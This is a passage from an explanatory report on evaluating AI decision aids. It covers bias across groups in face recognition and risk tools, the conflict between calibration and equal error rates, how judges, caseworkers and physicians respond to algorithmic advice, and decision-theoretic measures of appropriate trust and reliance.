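Once the label is as good as it can be, the evaluator fills in the table of misses and false alarms for each group. Both kinds of error need checking, because a tool can have similar rates of one across groups but different rates of the other. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) estimates that a pretrial tool called VPRAI rarely flags defendants who would have caused no trouble (near-perfect specificity), but that the share of genuine risks it catches differs by race.

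Bias is harder to assess in face recognition, where one group can have more errors of one kind and fewer of the other. A *false match* accepts an impostor as the person in the document, and a *false non-match* rejects a genuine traveller. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) reports that, at the same threshold, African-American faces generally produced more false matches than Caucasian faces but fewer false non-matches. Which group the program treats worse therefore depends on how serious each error is judged to be.

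### The Calgary calculation

The Calgary researchers' common scale is risk, calculated for one group at a time:

Risk = (cost of a false match × false match rate × share of impostors) + (cost of a false non-match × false non-match rate × share of genuine users)

This is expected harm per traveller. Lai and colleagues set the cost of a false match at 10, because it breaches security, and the cost of a false non-match at 1, because it inconveniences a traveller. They assumed that 90% of users are genuine. Their data were 14,126 images of 1,199 people, collected between 1993 and 1996. For people born in the 1930s, Lai and colleagues published this result:

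10 × 0.0208 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.0012 × 0.9 = 0.02188

The two error rates are in each other's places. In the results table of the original study, Lai and colleagues give 0.0208 as the false non-match rate and 0.0012 as the false match rate. The corrected sum is:

10 × 0.0012 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.0208 × 0.9 = 0.01992

The mistake makes little difference here only because the two weights, 10 × 0.1 and 1 × 0.9, are almost equal. The original study left out the shares of impostors and genuine users, and the same mistake there gave 0.2092 instead of 0.0328.

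With the rates in the right places, the formula gives these risks:

| Group | Accuracy | False non-match rate | False match rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.63% | 9.41% | 0.01% | 0.085 |
| Women | 89.08% | 12.33% | 0.03% | 0.111 |
| Men | 93.08% | 7.49% | 0.01% | 0.068 |
| Born in the 1930s | 96.97% | 2.08% | 0.12% | 0.020 |
| Born in the 1980s | 82.35% | 18.75% | 1.05% | 0.179 |

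Accuracy was 100% for people born in the 1920s and 82.35% for those born in the 1980s, a gap of 17.65 percentage points. Given when the photographs were taken, nobody in the youngest group was older than 16, so the result concerns children and teenagers and may not apply to young adults.

Other research only partly agrees. *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?* (2019) cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found false non-match rates of 5% for people in their twenties and 2% for people in their seventies, but more false matches among older people. The paper concludes that accuracy does not improve with age for newer programs based on deep learning.

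Which group has the higher risk can depend on the costs assigned to errors. Suppose one group has a false match rate of 0.2% and a false non-match rate of 1%, and another has rates of 0.05% and 2%. With the Calgary costs, the risk is 0.011 for the first group and 0.0185 for the second. If a false match costs 100 instead of 10, the risks are 0.029 and 0.023, so the first group has the higher risk.

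A single risk figure also doesn't show who is harmed. At a border, a false non-match delays the traveller, while a false match mainly harms everyone else. In a police search for a suspect, a false match may lead to the arrest of the innocent person who was matched. An evaluator should report the risk from each type of error alongside the total.

### Small groups and overlapping attributes

Lai and colleagues do not give the size of each group. The 82.35% accuracy for the group born in the 1980s could come from 14 correct answers out of 17. With a group that small, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 94%, which includes the overall accuracy of 91.63%, so the gap might be due to chance. The program's perfect scores on Native American and Pacific Islander faces are uncertain for the same reason. If a group had only 20 test cases, the true error rate could still be as high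 as about 14%.

Repeated images make the problem worse. The database has about 12 images per person, and a program that fails on one image of a person will probably fail on others. The interval should therefore be based on the number of people in the group, not the number of images.

Lai and colleagues calculate a traveller's risk by adding up the risks for six attributes: birth decade, gender, ethnicity, glasses, beard and mustache. This counts the same error several times, because one failure to recognize the traveller raises all six risks. For a white woman born in the 1960s with no glasses, beard or mustache, the corrected formula gives risks of 0.092, 0.111, 0.087, 0.083, 0.088 and 0.085, which add up to 0.547. That total is more than six times the average risk, although none of the six risks is far from average.

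Adding only the differences from the average would give her a risk of 0.123, which is more sensible but still wrong, because nearly all women are also in the "no beard" group and part of the gender gap would count twice. The direct solution is to measure the error rate among people who share all her attributes. Few combinations of attributes have enough people for that, so the usual substitute is a statistical model that estimates the effect of each attribute while holding the others fixed.

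### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Two reasonable definitions of fairness, calibration by group and equal error rates across groups, usually can't both hold. Calibration by group requires a stated risk to mean the same thing in every group. Suppose a court tool gives each defendant either a 60% or a 10% risk of reoffending, and these figures are exactly right for each of two groups. The groups differ only in the share of people who reoffend.

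| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 40 | 20 |
| Rated 60% | 60, of whom 36 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Rated 10% | 40, of whom 4 reoffend | 80, of whom 8 reoffend |
| Wrongly rated high | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Wrongly rated low | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but a defendant in Group 1 who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high rating as a similar defendant in Group 2.

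Suppose a different tool has equal error rates, catching 75% of reoffenders in each group and wrongly flagging 20% of the rest. In Group 1 it flags 42 people, 30 of whom reoffend (71%). In Group 2 it flags 31 people, 15 of whom reoffend (48%). Flagged defendants in Group 2 are less likely to reoffend, so a judge who treats all flagged defendants alike will be too harsh on that group. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate, or in special cases such as perfect prediction.

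If the aim is to minimize expected harm and errors do the same harm in both groups, calibration matters more, because acting on a probability makes sense only if the probability is right. The error rates will then differ between the groups. But this assumes that 40 and 20 are the true numbers of reoffenders. If they are numbers of arrests, and police watch Group 1 more closely, a calibrated tool reproduces the bias of the police. Equalizing the error rates doesn't solve this, because the evaluator would measure them against the same arrests. An evaluator should therefore question the label before choosing between the two definitions, and report both results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies of court tools report calibration.

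### From a fair model to fair decisions

An unbiased model can still lead to biased decisions if users follow it for one group and override it for another. In Kentucky, for example, state law recommended from June 2011 that judges set no money bail for defendants with a low or moderate risk score. Judges already received the risk ratings, so the main change was the recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. A likely reason is that it let judges share the blame if a released defendant caused trouble.

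According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges ignored the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and racial disparities in pretrial release grew. This comparison comes from an earlier version of the Kentucky research and does not appear in the abstract of Albright's 2025 paper, so it calls for more caution than the main result.

*Ghosting the Machine* reports that judges in Virginia sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. But a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that if judges had always followed the tool, racial disparities might have increased slightly, and incarceration of defendants under 23 would have risen relative to older ones. Judges apparently treated youth as a reason for leniency, even though it raised a defendant's risk score. In the published version, *Algorithmic Risk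 Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the judges' departures from the advice suggest they had other objectives.

Child protection has produced the most encouraging results. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 reports of neglect from before and after Allegheny County introduced the tool. Before the county used the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. Most of the change was among reports with the highest scores, which staff investigate by default unless a supervisor approves an exception. The study was not randomized, and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool.

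An earlier article on the same tool, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), credits the staff with reducing disparities. The two accounts are compatible because they use different baselines: Rittenhouse and colleagues compare staff who have the tool with staff who don't, whereas GroupLens compares staff who have the tool with the tool alone. Most of the workers GroupLens interviewed had not set out to reduce disparities. For instance, they considered a parent's old criminal record in context rather than automatically counting it against the family.

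Two randomized trials suggest that such tools need not widen racial gaps. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 reported families and gave child protection teams access to a risk score for a randomly selected group of them. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children in that group, with no change in the overall number of investigations. Access to the score also reduced investigations of low-risk Black children, whom teams otherwise investigated far more often than other low-risk children. However, Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County and found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

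*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that most directly measured changes of mind. Fifty US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain. A white man played the patient for 25 of them and a Black woman for the other 25, using the same script. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment. After each answer, they saw or requested advice from the language model GPT-4 and could then change their answer.

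| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Scores rose by about 18 percentage points in both groups, with no detectable difference in the gain between patients (p = 0.88). But with 25 physicians per group and one case, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. Every physician received the advice, so part of the gain may come from having a second look at the question. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers, but here physicians unexpectedly did better with the Black woman even before the advice, perhaps because a researcher was watching. The trial therefore shows that advice did not create a detectable new gap, but it can't show whether advice would reduce a bias against Black women.

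*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) provides a larger but less controlled comparison in hiring, covering 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal that employs Kaya. It measures gender balance by dividing the selection rate of one gender by that of the other among qualified candidates, so that 1 means parity. The candidates whom recruiters contacted were closer to parity when recruiters had looked at the software's suggestions before searching than when they had skipped them. The suggestions alone were less balanced than the recruiters' own choices, so testing only the software would have been misleading. But recruiters chose which jobs to use the suggestions for, and those jobs may have differed in other ways.

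Unequal override rates between groups do not prove bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges see things a model doesn't, some informative and others, such as a defendant's demeanour, mostly noise. An evaluator should compare override rates between groups at the same score, separately for lenient and harsh advice, and then check whether the overrides were right equally often in each group. That check is difficult in court because the outcome of a harsh decision stays unknown.

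### Deciding what to do about a bias

The remedy depends on where the bias is. More data can help if a group is too small in the sample, but not if the label is wrong, since extra arrest records would contain the same distortion. If the stated probabilities are too high or too low for one group, developers can recalibrate them for that group, where the law allows it. They can also remove correlations with protected traits from the data, or add a fairness constraint when they train the model. A constraint usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so the evaluator should recalculate the expected harm for each group afterwards.

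Organizations often rely on human review, but reviewers make errors too, including some caused by automation bias. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked pairs of faces that an algorithm had wrongly matched. They judged 8.5% to 21% of these pairs to be the same person, and did worse when the algorithm's threshold was stricter, because the faces in the remaining false matches looked more alike. They also recognized only 67% of the genuine pairs.

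Sending only uncertain cases to a person can also disadvantage some groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who sees a yellow flag whenever the model is unsure about an applicant. Uncertainty is often highest for groups with little data, so lenders use the most discretion on their applications. A good lender could add knowledge that the model lacks. But if lenders tend to reject such applicants when the model would have approved them, the flag leads to more rejections in these groups, even though it was meant to protect them.

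Another option is to tell users about the bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tests this with parole decisions. Participants decided cases without advice, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a statement that its bias was low or high. The statements made decisions fairer. However, the participants were not parole officers, and the researchers generated the bias levels at random instead of measuring them in a real system. An organization that wants to use such statements should first test them on its own staff, with bias figures from its own audit.

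## Measuring trust: when users should accept advice, and whether they do

A user who checked every recommendation would lose most of the time that the system could save, and a user who checked none would pass on all its errors. Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman proposed a rule in 1998 for deciding what to check, and Lai and colleagues restate it for officers who compare faces at a border. The user should accept the advice unchecked if:

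Trust > 1 − (cost of checking ÷ cost of a wrong acceptance)

### Where the threshold comes from

Let *p* be the user's trust, meaning the probability they assign to the advice being right. Accepting the advice unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a wrong acceptance. Checking costs the same whether the advice is right or wrong, and a perfect check leaves no errors. Accepting unchecked therefore has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × the cost of a wrong acceptance is less than the cost of checking, which rearranges into the rule *p* > 1 − (cost of checking ÷ cost of a wrong acceptance).

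Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and a wrong acceptance does as much harm as losing 100 minutes. The trust threshold for accepting without a check is then 1 − 5/100, or 0.95. If a user's trust is 0.97, the expected loss from accepting is 3 minutes, which is less than the check would take, so the user should accept. At a trust of 0.90 the expected loss rises to 10 minutes, and the user should check.

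Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only half of them, it prevents only half of the harm, and the threshold becomes 1 − 5/(0.5 × 100), or 0.90. At a trust of 0.92, a user who accepts the advice loses 8 minutes on average, while one who checks it loses 9 (5 on the check and 4 on the errors it misses). A worse check therefore justifies accepting more doubtful advice, because checking prevents less harm for the same time spent. If the check caught 5% of errors or fewer, it would never be worth making.

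Checking can also lead users to reject correct advice. Suppose people reviewing face matches catch 85% of the false ones but reject 33% of the genuine ones, roughly as in the experiment on human review, and either mistake wastes 100 minutes. The threshold for accepting a match without checking it then falls to about 0.68, so reviewers should accept most of a good system's matches unchecked.

The rule omits a third option, setting the advice aside without checking it. If discarding correct advice also loses 100 minutes, this option loses the least time on average when trust is below 5/100, or 5%. At the threshold of 93, about 9% of eCARTv5 alerts were correct. That is above 5%, so on these figures a nurse should check them. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, gives its artificial users the same three options. Their choice depends on trust, how much effort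 they have left and the stakes. The simulation sets the stakes at 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for everyday explanations, and users accept everything when the stakes are zero.

Users should base their trust on the recommendation at hand, not on the system's average accuracy. Suppose 80% of a system's recommendations have a 99% chance of being right and the other 20% have an 80% chance. The average is 95.2%, just above the threshold for accepting advice. The expected time lost per case is 4.8 minutes if the user accepts everything, 5 minutes if they check everything, and 1.8 minutes if they check only the doubtful fifth. Users can check selectively only if the system shows which cases are doubtful, for instance through well-calibrated probabilities.

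### When trust differs from trustworthiness

Users choose according to their trust, but the cost they pay depends on the system's trustworthiness. With the threshold at 0.95:

| Trust | Trustworthiness | What the user does | Expected cost (minutes) | Cost of the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.90 | Accepts unchecked | 10 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | Checks | 5 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | Checks | 5 | 5 |
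| 0.96 | 0.99 | Accepts unchecked | 1 | 1 |

Misplaced trust does harm only when the threshold lies between the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness. The user in the third row, for example, trusts the system far too little but loses nothing. A user who trusts too little wastes at most 5 minutes per case, the time one check takes, while a user who trusts too much can lose up to 95 minutes per case if the advice is always wrong.

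When users can't check the advice, they have to combine it with their own impression. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) models this for aids that give a yes-or-no answer. If the aid is half as good as the person at telling yes cases from no cases, it can add very little even with ideal trust. Too little trust loses only that small benefit, but too much may leave the person worse off than with no aid. If the aid is three times as good as the person, too little trust makes the pair worse than the aid alone. An evaluator should therefore worry most about over-trust in weak aids and under-trust in strong ones.

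### Questionnaires, agreement and switching

Researchers measure trust and reliance in several ways, which are not interchangeable.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | Users rate statements about the system | Whether the rating is too high or too low |
| Stated probability | Users say how many of the next 100 recommendations will be right | What users do |
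| Agreement rate | Share of final decisions that match the advice | Whether users would have decided the same without it |
| Switch rate | Share of disagreements in which users change to the system's answer | Whether they were right to change |
| Checking rate | Share of recommendations for which users look at the evidence | Whether the check found the errors |

A typical questionnaire item, from *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), is "I can trust the information presented by the advisor." In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants rate on a single seven-point scale whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. Such ratings can show that one display inspires more trust than another, but not whether trust is too high, because nobody knows what accuracy a 5 out of 7 stands for. Asking users for a probability solves this problem,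 because the evaluator can compare the answer directly with the system's trustworthiness. If users give a probability for each case, the evaluator can also draw a reliability diagram for the user, like the one for the system.

Agreement is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a user may have reached the same answer without the advice. Suppose a radiologist and a system would independently give the same answer on 85% of scans. If the radiologist ignores the advice, their agreement rate is 85%. If the radiologist switches to the system's answer in a third of the disagreements, it rises only to 90%. The switch rate differs more clearly, at 0% in the first case and 33% in the second.

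To calculate a switch rate, the evaluator needs to know what the user thought before seeing the advice. The usual design comes from research on human advisers. A "judge" makes a decision, hears from an "advisor" and may then revise it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who receive AI advice, and 20 used this kind of two-step procedure. When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far the user moves toward the system's answer, divided by the distance between that answer and the user's first one. If a nurse puts a patient's risk at 10%, sees a system's estimate of 30% and settles on 15%, she has moved 5 of the 20 percentage points, so the weight of advice is 0.25.

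An evaluator of an alarm system should measure how people respond to silence as well as to alarms. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses *compliance* for how people respond when an alarm sounds. Some researchers reserve "reliance" for how people behave when it stays silent, which is narrower than the meaning used here. The two responses are partly independent. A nurse who answers every alert promptly may still check on patients whose alarms are silent, or she may take silence as proof that all is well.

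### Why stated trust and behaviour diverge

Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire, and almost all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

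More recent studies find a loose link between stated trust and behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, people who reported more trust in the AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425). Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People with more trust also used the underlying evidence less (a weaker correlation of −0.29). *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that reliance doesn't consistently fall when reported trust does. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work which found that a person's general tendency to trust does not predict reliance on AI.

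Part of the gap is reasonable. By the rule above, a user with a trust of 0.93 should check the advice if an error would lose them 100 minutes and accept it if an error would lose them 50, so the same trust can produce opposite behaviour. Users also compare the system with themselves. Someone who gives the system a 60% chance of being right should follow it on a question they would otherwise guess at, and overrule it on one they are sure about. A trust rating given at the end of a session averages over all these cases.

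Other causes are more worrying. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the third experiment, the model was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant had given confidently.

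Participants who learned the correct answer after each question gave in to the previously accurate model 67% of the time and to the previously inaccurate one 21% of the time. Participants without that feedback gave in 38% and 48% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had still noticed something about the model's record, because it affected how deceptive they rated the model, but it did not affect their decisions on the last question.

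The form of the advice mattered too. Among participants who received feedback and had an accurate adviser, a conversation persuaded 67%, compared with 25% for a bare statement of the answer, although the adviser's track record was equally good in both groups. In the fourth experiment, participants accepted the model's answer in 83% of disagreements on the first question, before they had any evidence of its accuracy. Reliance after a perfect record was not significantly higher. Participants seem to have started with high trust and lowered it only when they saw errors. The model was following instructions to argue, often for false answers, so these percentages don't carry over to an ordinary decision support system.

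*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cites a demanding standard, under which trust is appropriate only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust that matches the system's accuracy by chance doesn't meet this standard, because the user would not notice if the accuracy changed. Researchers test this by varying the accuracy and checking whether users' reliance changes with it. In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants' reliance changed with accuracy only when they received feedback. Many hospital staff lack this feedback, since early treatment can hide whether a warning was right.

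### The usual definition of appropriate reliance

Since neither a rating nor a switch rate shows whether users were right to follow the advice, many researchers add the correct answer. They define *appropriate reliance* as following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four possible outcomes when exactly one of the two, the user's first answer or the advice, is correct:

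- The advice is right and the user switches to it: correct reliance on the AI.
- The advice is right and the user refuses it: incorrect self-reliance, a form of under-reliance.
- The advice is wrong and the user keeps the correct answer: correct self-reliance.
- The advice is wrong and the user switches to it: over-reliance.

Two percentages summarize how well users judge advice: the share of right advice they accepted and the share of wrong advice they refused. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took this approach. Another ten used an older version based only on the advice and the final decision. It counts a case as over-reliance even if the user had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, when the system could not have influenced them.

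Both versions use information that the user didn't have. Suppose a user and a system disagree on 100 cases, and exactly one of them is right in each. The system reports high confidence in 50 cases and is right in 40 of them. It reports low confidence in the other 50 and is right in 20. If the user has nothing else to go on, the best policy is to follow the system when its confidence is high and keep their first answer when it is low. That gives 40 + 30 = 70 correct decisions.

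| | Times the system is followed | Correct decisions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow | 0 | 40 | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 |
| Always follow | 100 | 60 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| Best policy | 50 | 70 | 40 of 60 | 30 of 40 |
| Best policy that follows 70 times | 70 | 66 | 48 of 60 | 18 of 40 |
| An actual user | 70 | 60 | 45 of 60 | 15 of 40 |

By the usual definition, someone who follows the best policy over-relies 10 times and under-relies 20 times, even though nobody with the same information could be expected to do better. The actual user accepts more of the right advice than the best policy does (75% against 67%), so an evaluator who looked only at that column would wrongly rank the user above the best policy.

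The main criticism in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is that the usual definition of appropriate reliance counts a good decision as a failure if it turns out badly. The definition also treats all failures alike, whether the user's and the system's chances of being right were almost equal or far apart.

Guo and colleagues add that the definition can lead to contradictory conclusions. Suppose the system is right in 80 of 100 disagreements and nothing distinguishes the good advice from the bad. Always following it would give 80 correct decisions. A user who follows it 90 times at random will, on average, accept 72 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones, and refuse 8 right ones and 2 wrong ones, which gives 74 correct decisions. This user would do better by following the system more, yet most of the mistakes (18 of 26) count as over-reliance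 under the usual definition, which suggests following it less.

Choosing which advice to accept helps only if the user can tell which advice to doubt. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives the example of an aid that is right 70% of the time. After some thought, a user accepts its advice in half the cases and solves the rest alone in the time that remains, with 40% accuracy. If that thought does not help the user tell good advice from bad, overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%. A user who could have scored 60% by working alone from the start would have done better without the aid.

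### Separating how often from which

Guo and colleagues compare the user with an imaginary decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it as well as possible. Their *reliance level* is the switch rate from the table of measures. It excludes cases where the user and the system agree, because nobody can tell whom the user followed. The appropriate level is the one that gives the best expected result, so a single outcome can't show that a user over-relies or under-relies.

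The framework then uses four scores:

- The *rational baseline* is the better of two simple policies, always following the system and never following it. In the example it is 60.
- The *rational benchmark* is the best expected score for someone who uses all the available information about each case. In the example it is 70.
- The benchmark at the user's own reliance level is the best score for someone who follows the system as often as the user does but picks the best cases for it. A user who follows the system 70 times should do so in all 50 high-confidence cases, where it is right 40 times, and in 20 of the low-confidence cases, where it is right 8 times. The user's own answer is right in 18 of the remaining 30. The total is 66.
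- The user's actual score is 60.

The gap between baseline and benchmark, 10 correct decisions, is the most that combining person and system could add. It serves as the unit for two kinds of loss:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at the user's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (70 − 66) ÷ 10 = 0.4

Discrimination loss = (benchmark at the user's reliance level − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = (66 − 60) ÷ 10 = 0.6

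*Reliance loss* is the performance lost by following the system too often or too seldom. *Discrimination loss*, which is separate from a model's discrimination, is the performance lost by following the system in the wrong cases. The user in the example should follow the system 50 times instead of 70, but following it too often accounts for only 4 of the 10 lost decisions. The other 6 come from refusing some high-confidence advice and accepting too much low-confidence advice. The two losses add up to 1, so the user did no better than someone who always followed the system.

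However, the user was better than chance at choosing when to follow the system. Following it in 70 cases chosen at random would have given 54 correct decisions on average and a total loss of 1.6. A total loss below 1 means that the person and the system together beat the better of the two alone, which is called synergy.

The two kinds of loss need different remedies. Telling users how accurate the system is overall might reduce reliance loss. Reducing discrimination loss requires helping them tell cases apart, for example by displaying the system's confidence more clearly. The scores can also be based on harm instead of correct decisions. If a missed deterioration is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to follow the system's warnings far more readily than its reassurances, and the framework scores users against that policy.

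### Three experiments, analysed again

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to the data from three published experiments.

Bansal and colleagues asked people to answer multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some participants also saw explanations of the advice. People with advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no detectable further improvement. Explanations raised scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations led people to rely too much on the AI.

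The new analysis confirms that participants followed the AI more often than was best, but this lowered their scores very little. In every version of the experiment, the best possible score at the participants' own reliance level was very close to the best possible score overall. Nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Participants also achieved only a small part of the gain available from combining their answers with the AI's. Making people generally more sceptical of the AI would have addressed the smaller problem. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should instead help people tell the questions the AI is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong.

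In the second experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Lai and Tan measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's answers, and found that both trust and performance rose as the AI supplied more information. Guo and colleagues point out that always following the AI would have beaten the participants in every version. The AI was so much better than the people that even perfect use of their answers would have raised its score only marginally. The experiment could show which display led people to defer to the AI, but it was badly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together.

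Participants who saw a statement of the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its answer. The two groups had similar reliance loss, but the accuracy group had lower discrimination loss. This is puzzling because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review, so it can't show which of the AI's answers to doubt. Guo and colleagues suggest that participants learned something from the figure about how the AI's answers relate to the truth, but they did not test this.

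In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the case, and others made their own prediction first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the new analysis, people who predicted first had a reliance level closer to the best one, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have helped them follow the AI about as often as they should, but not to choose when to follow it. This is the least secure of the three findings, because a sentence in the appendix about a second estimation method appears to report the opposite for reliance loss.

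A newer experiment shows that a design can easily change how much people rely on advice without improving the quality of that reliance. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed.

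Participants who saw that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Seeing a conflict made no difference. The extra detail did not help participants tell good advice from bad. When an AI is right three times out of four, following it more often may still raise the average score, so a developer who measured only accuracy could wrongly conclude that the detail had helped people judge the advice.

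### What the method needs, and where it is weak

The framework requires knowing the user's judgment before they see the advice. If users see the case and the advice together, nobody records a first answer, and the analyst has to estimate it from other data. Asking for a first answer takes time, which staff on a busy ward may not have, and it may also change how much users rely on the advice. If deciding first brings reliance closer to the right level, as the analysis of the re-arrest experiment suggests, then a study that asks for first answers will make users look better than they are in daily work. An evaluator could test for this by asking for first answers on a random sample of cases and comparing the final decisions with those on the rest. The framework also assumes that users form a view and look at the advice. A nurse who dismisses alerts without reading them has a low switch rate,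 but not because she considered the alerts and disagreed with them.

Estimating the benchmark takes a lot of data. In the example, the system was right in 20 of 50 low-confidence disagreements. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy in these cases runs from about 28% to 54%, so it isn't certain that ignoring low-confidence advice is the best policy.

The problem is worse when every case is unique, as with free text or a full patient record. An analyst who treats each case as its own category assumes that the imaginary decision-maker knows every answer, so the benchmark again relies on hindsight. In the example, the benchmark would rise from 70 to 100, and the best score at the user's reliance level from 66 to 90. Reliance loss would fall from 0.4 to 0.25, and discrimination loss would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. The error therefore biases the result toward the conclusion that Guo and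 colleagues reached about the law school questions.

Their main results use the method that overfits in this way, and they describe the result as an upper bound on the benchmark. When they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped, which gives a lower bound, discrimination loss was still the main problem in the law school experiment. That makes the conclusion more credible, though it rests on one experiment with online participants.

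Dividing by the gap between baseline and benchmark makes minor differences in score look large when the gap is small. If perfect use of the information would add one correct decision in 100, one extra mistake per 100 decisions counts as a loss of 1. Evaluators should always report the scores alongside the two losses. For the hotel reviews, the small gap was the most useful result, because it showed there was little to gain from combining people with that AI.

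The imaginary decision-maker also knows only what the researchers recorded. In an online experiment, that is everything the participant saw. On a ward, a nurse can see that a patient looks grey, and if nobody records it, her best decisions may look like lucky departures from the benchmark. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) offers a way to measure this kind of information. The analyst calculates how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the AI's predictions alone, then adds the human decisions and calculates again. Any improvement comes from information that the people had and the AI lacked. A similar calculation that starts with the human decisions can show that staff are neglecting something, such as a laboratory result that would still improve predictions when added.

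The framework has some limits that have no remedy yet. It assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't fit a doctor who picks a dose between their own estimate and the system's recommendation. It also doesn't separate users who misjudge the system from users who misjudge themselves, although the first group needs information about the AI and the second about their own record. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trying to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

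The evidence behind these measures comes mostly from people with no stake in the decision. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices, many of them crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Most measured reliance in individual interactions, not how it develops over time. A hospital can use these measures, but it will have to collect the data from its own staff.

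## Combining risk, trust and bias in one causal model

Risk, trust and bias affect one another when a system is in use. Suppose a border officer thinks that 97% of a face recognition program's matches are right. If the threshold for accepting a match unchecked is 95%, as in the earlier example, she should accept them all. She then learns that only 90% of the matches for teenagers are right. Her trust in those matches should fall below the threshold, and she should start checking them.

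Lai and colleagues propose modelling such chains with a *causal network*, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The most common kind is the Bayesian network.

### How a Bayesian network works

Each variable in a Bayesian network is a node, and arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The arrows cannot form a loop. Every node has a *conditional probability table*, which gives the chance of each of its states for every combination of its direct causes' states.

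A hypothetical ward alert can go off because the patient is deteriorating or because a sensor has come loose. Of all patients, 5% are deteriorating and 10% have a loose sensor, and neither affects the other. The second column below is the alert's conditional probability table. The other columns apply it to 10,000 patients.

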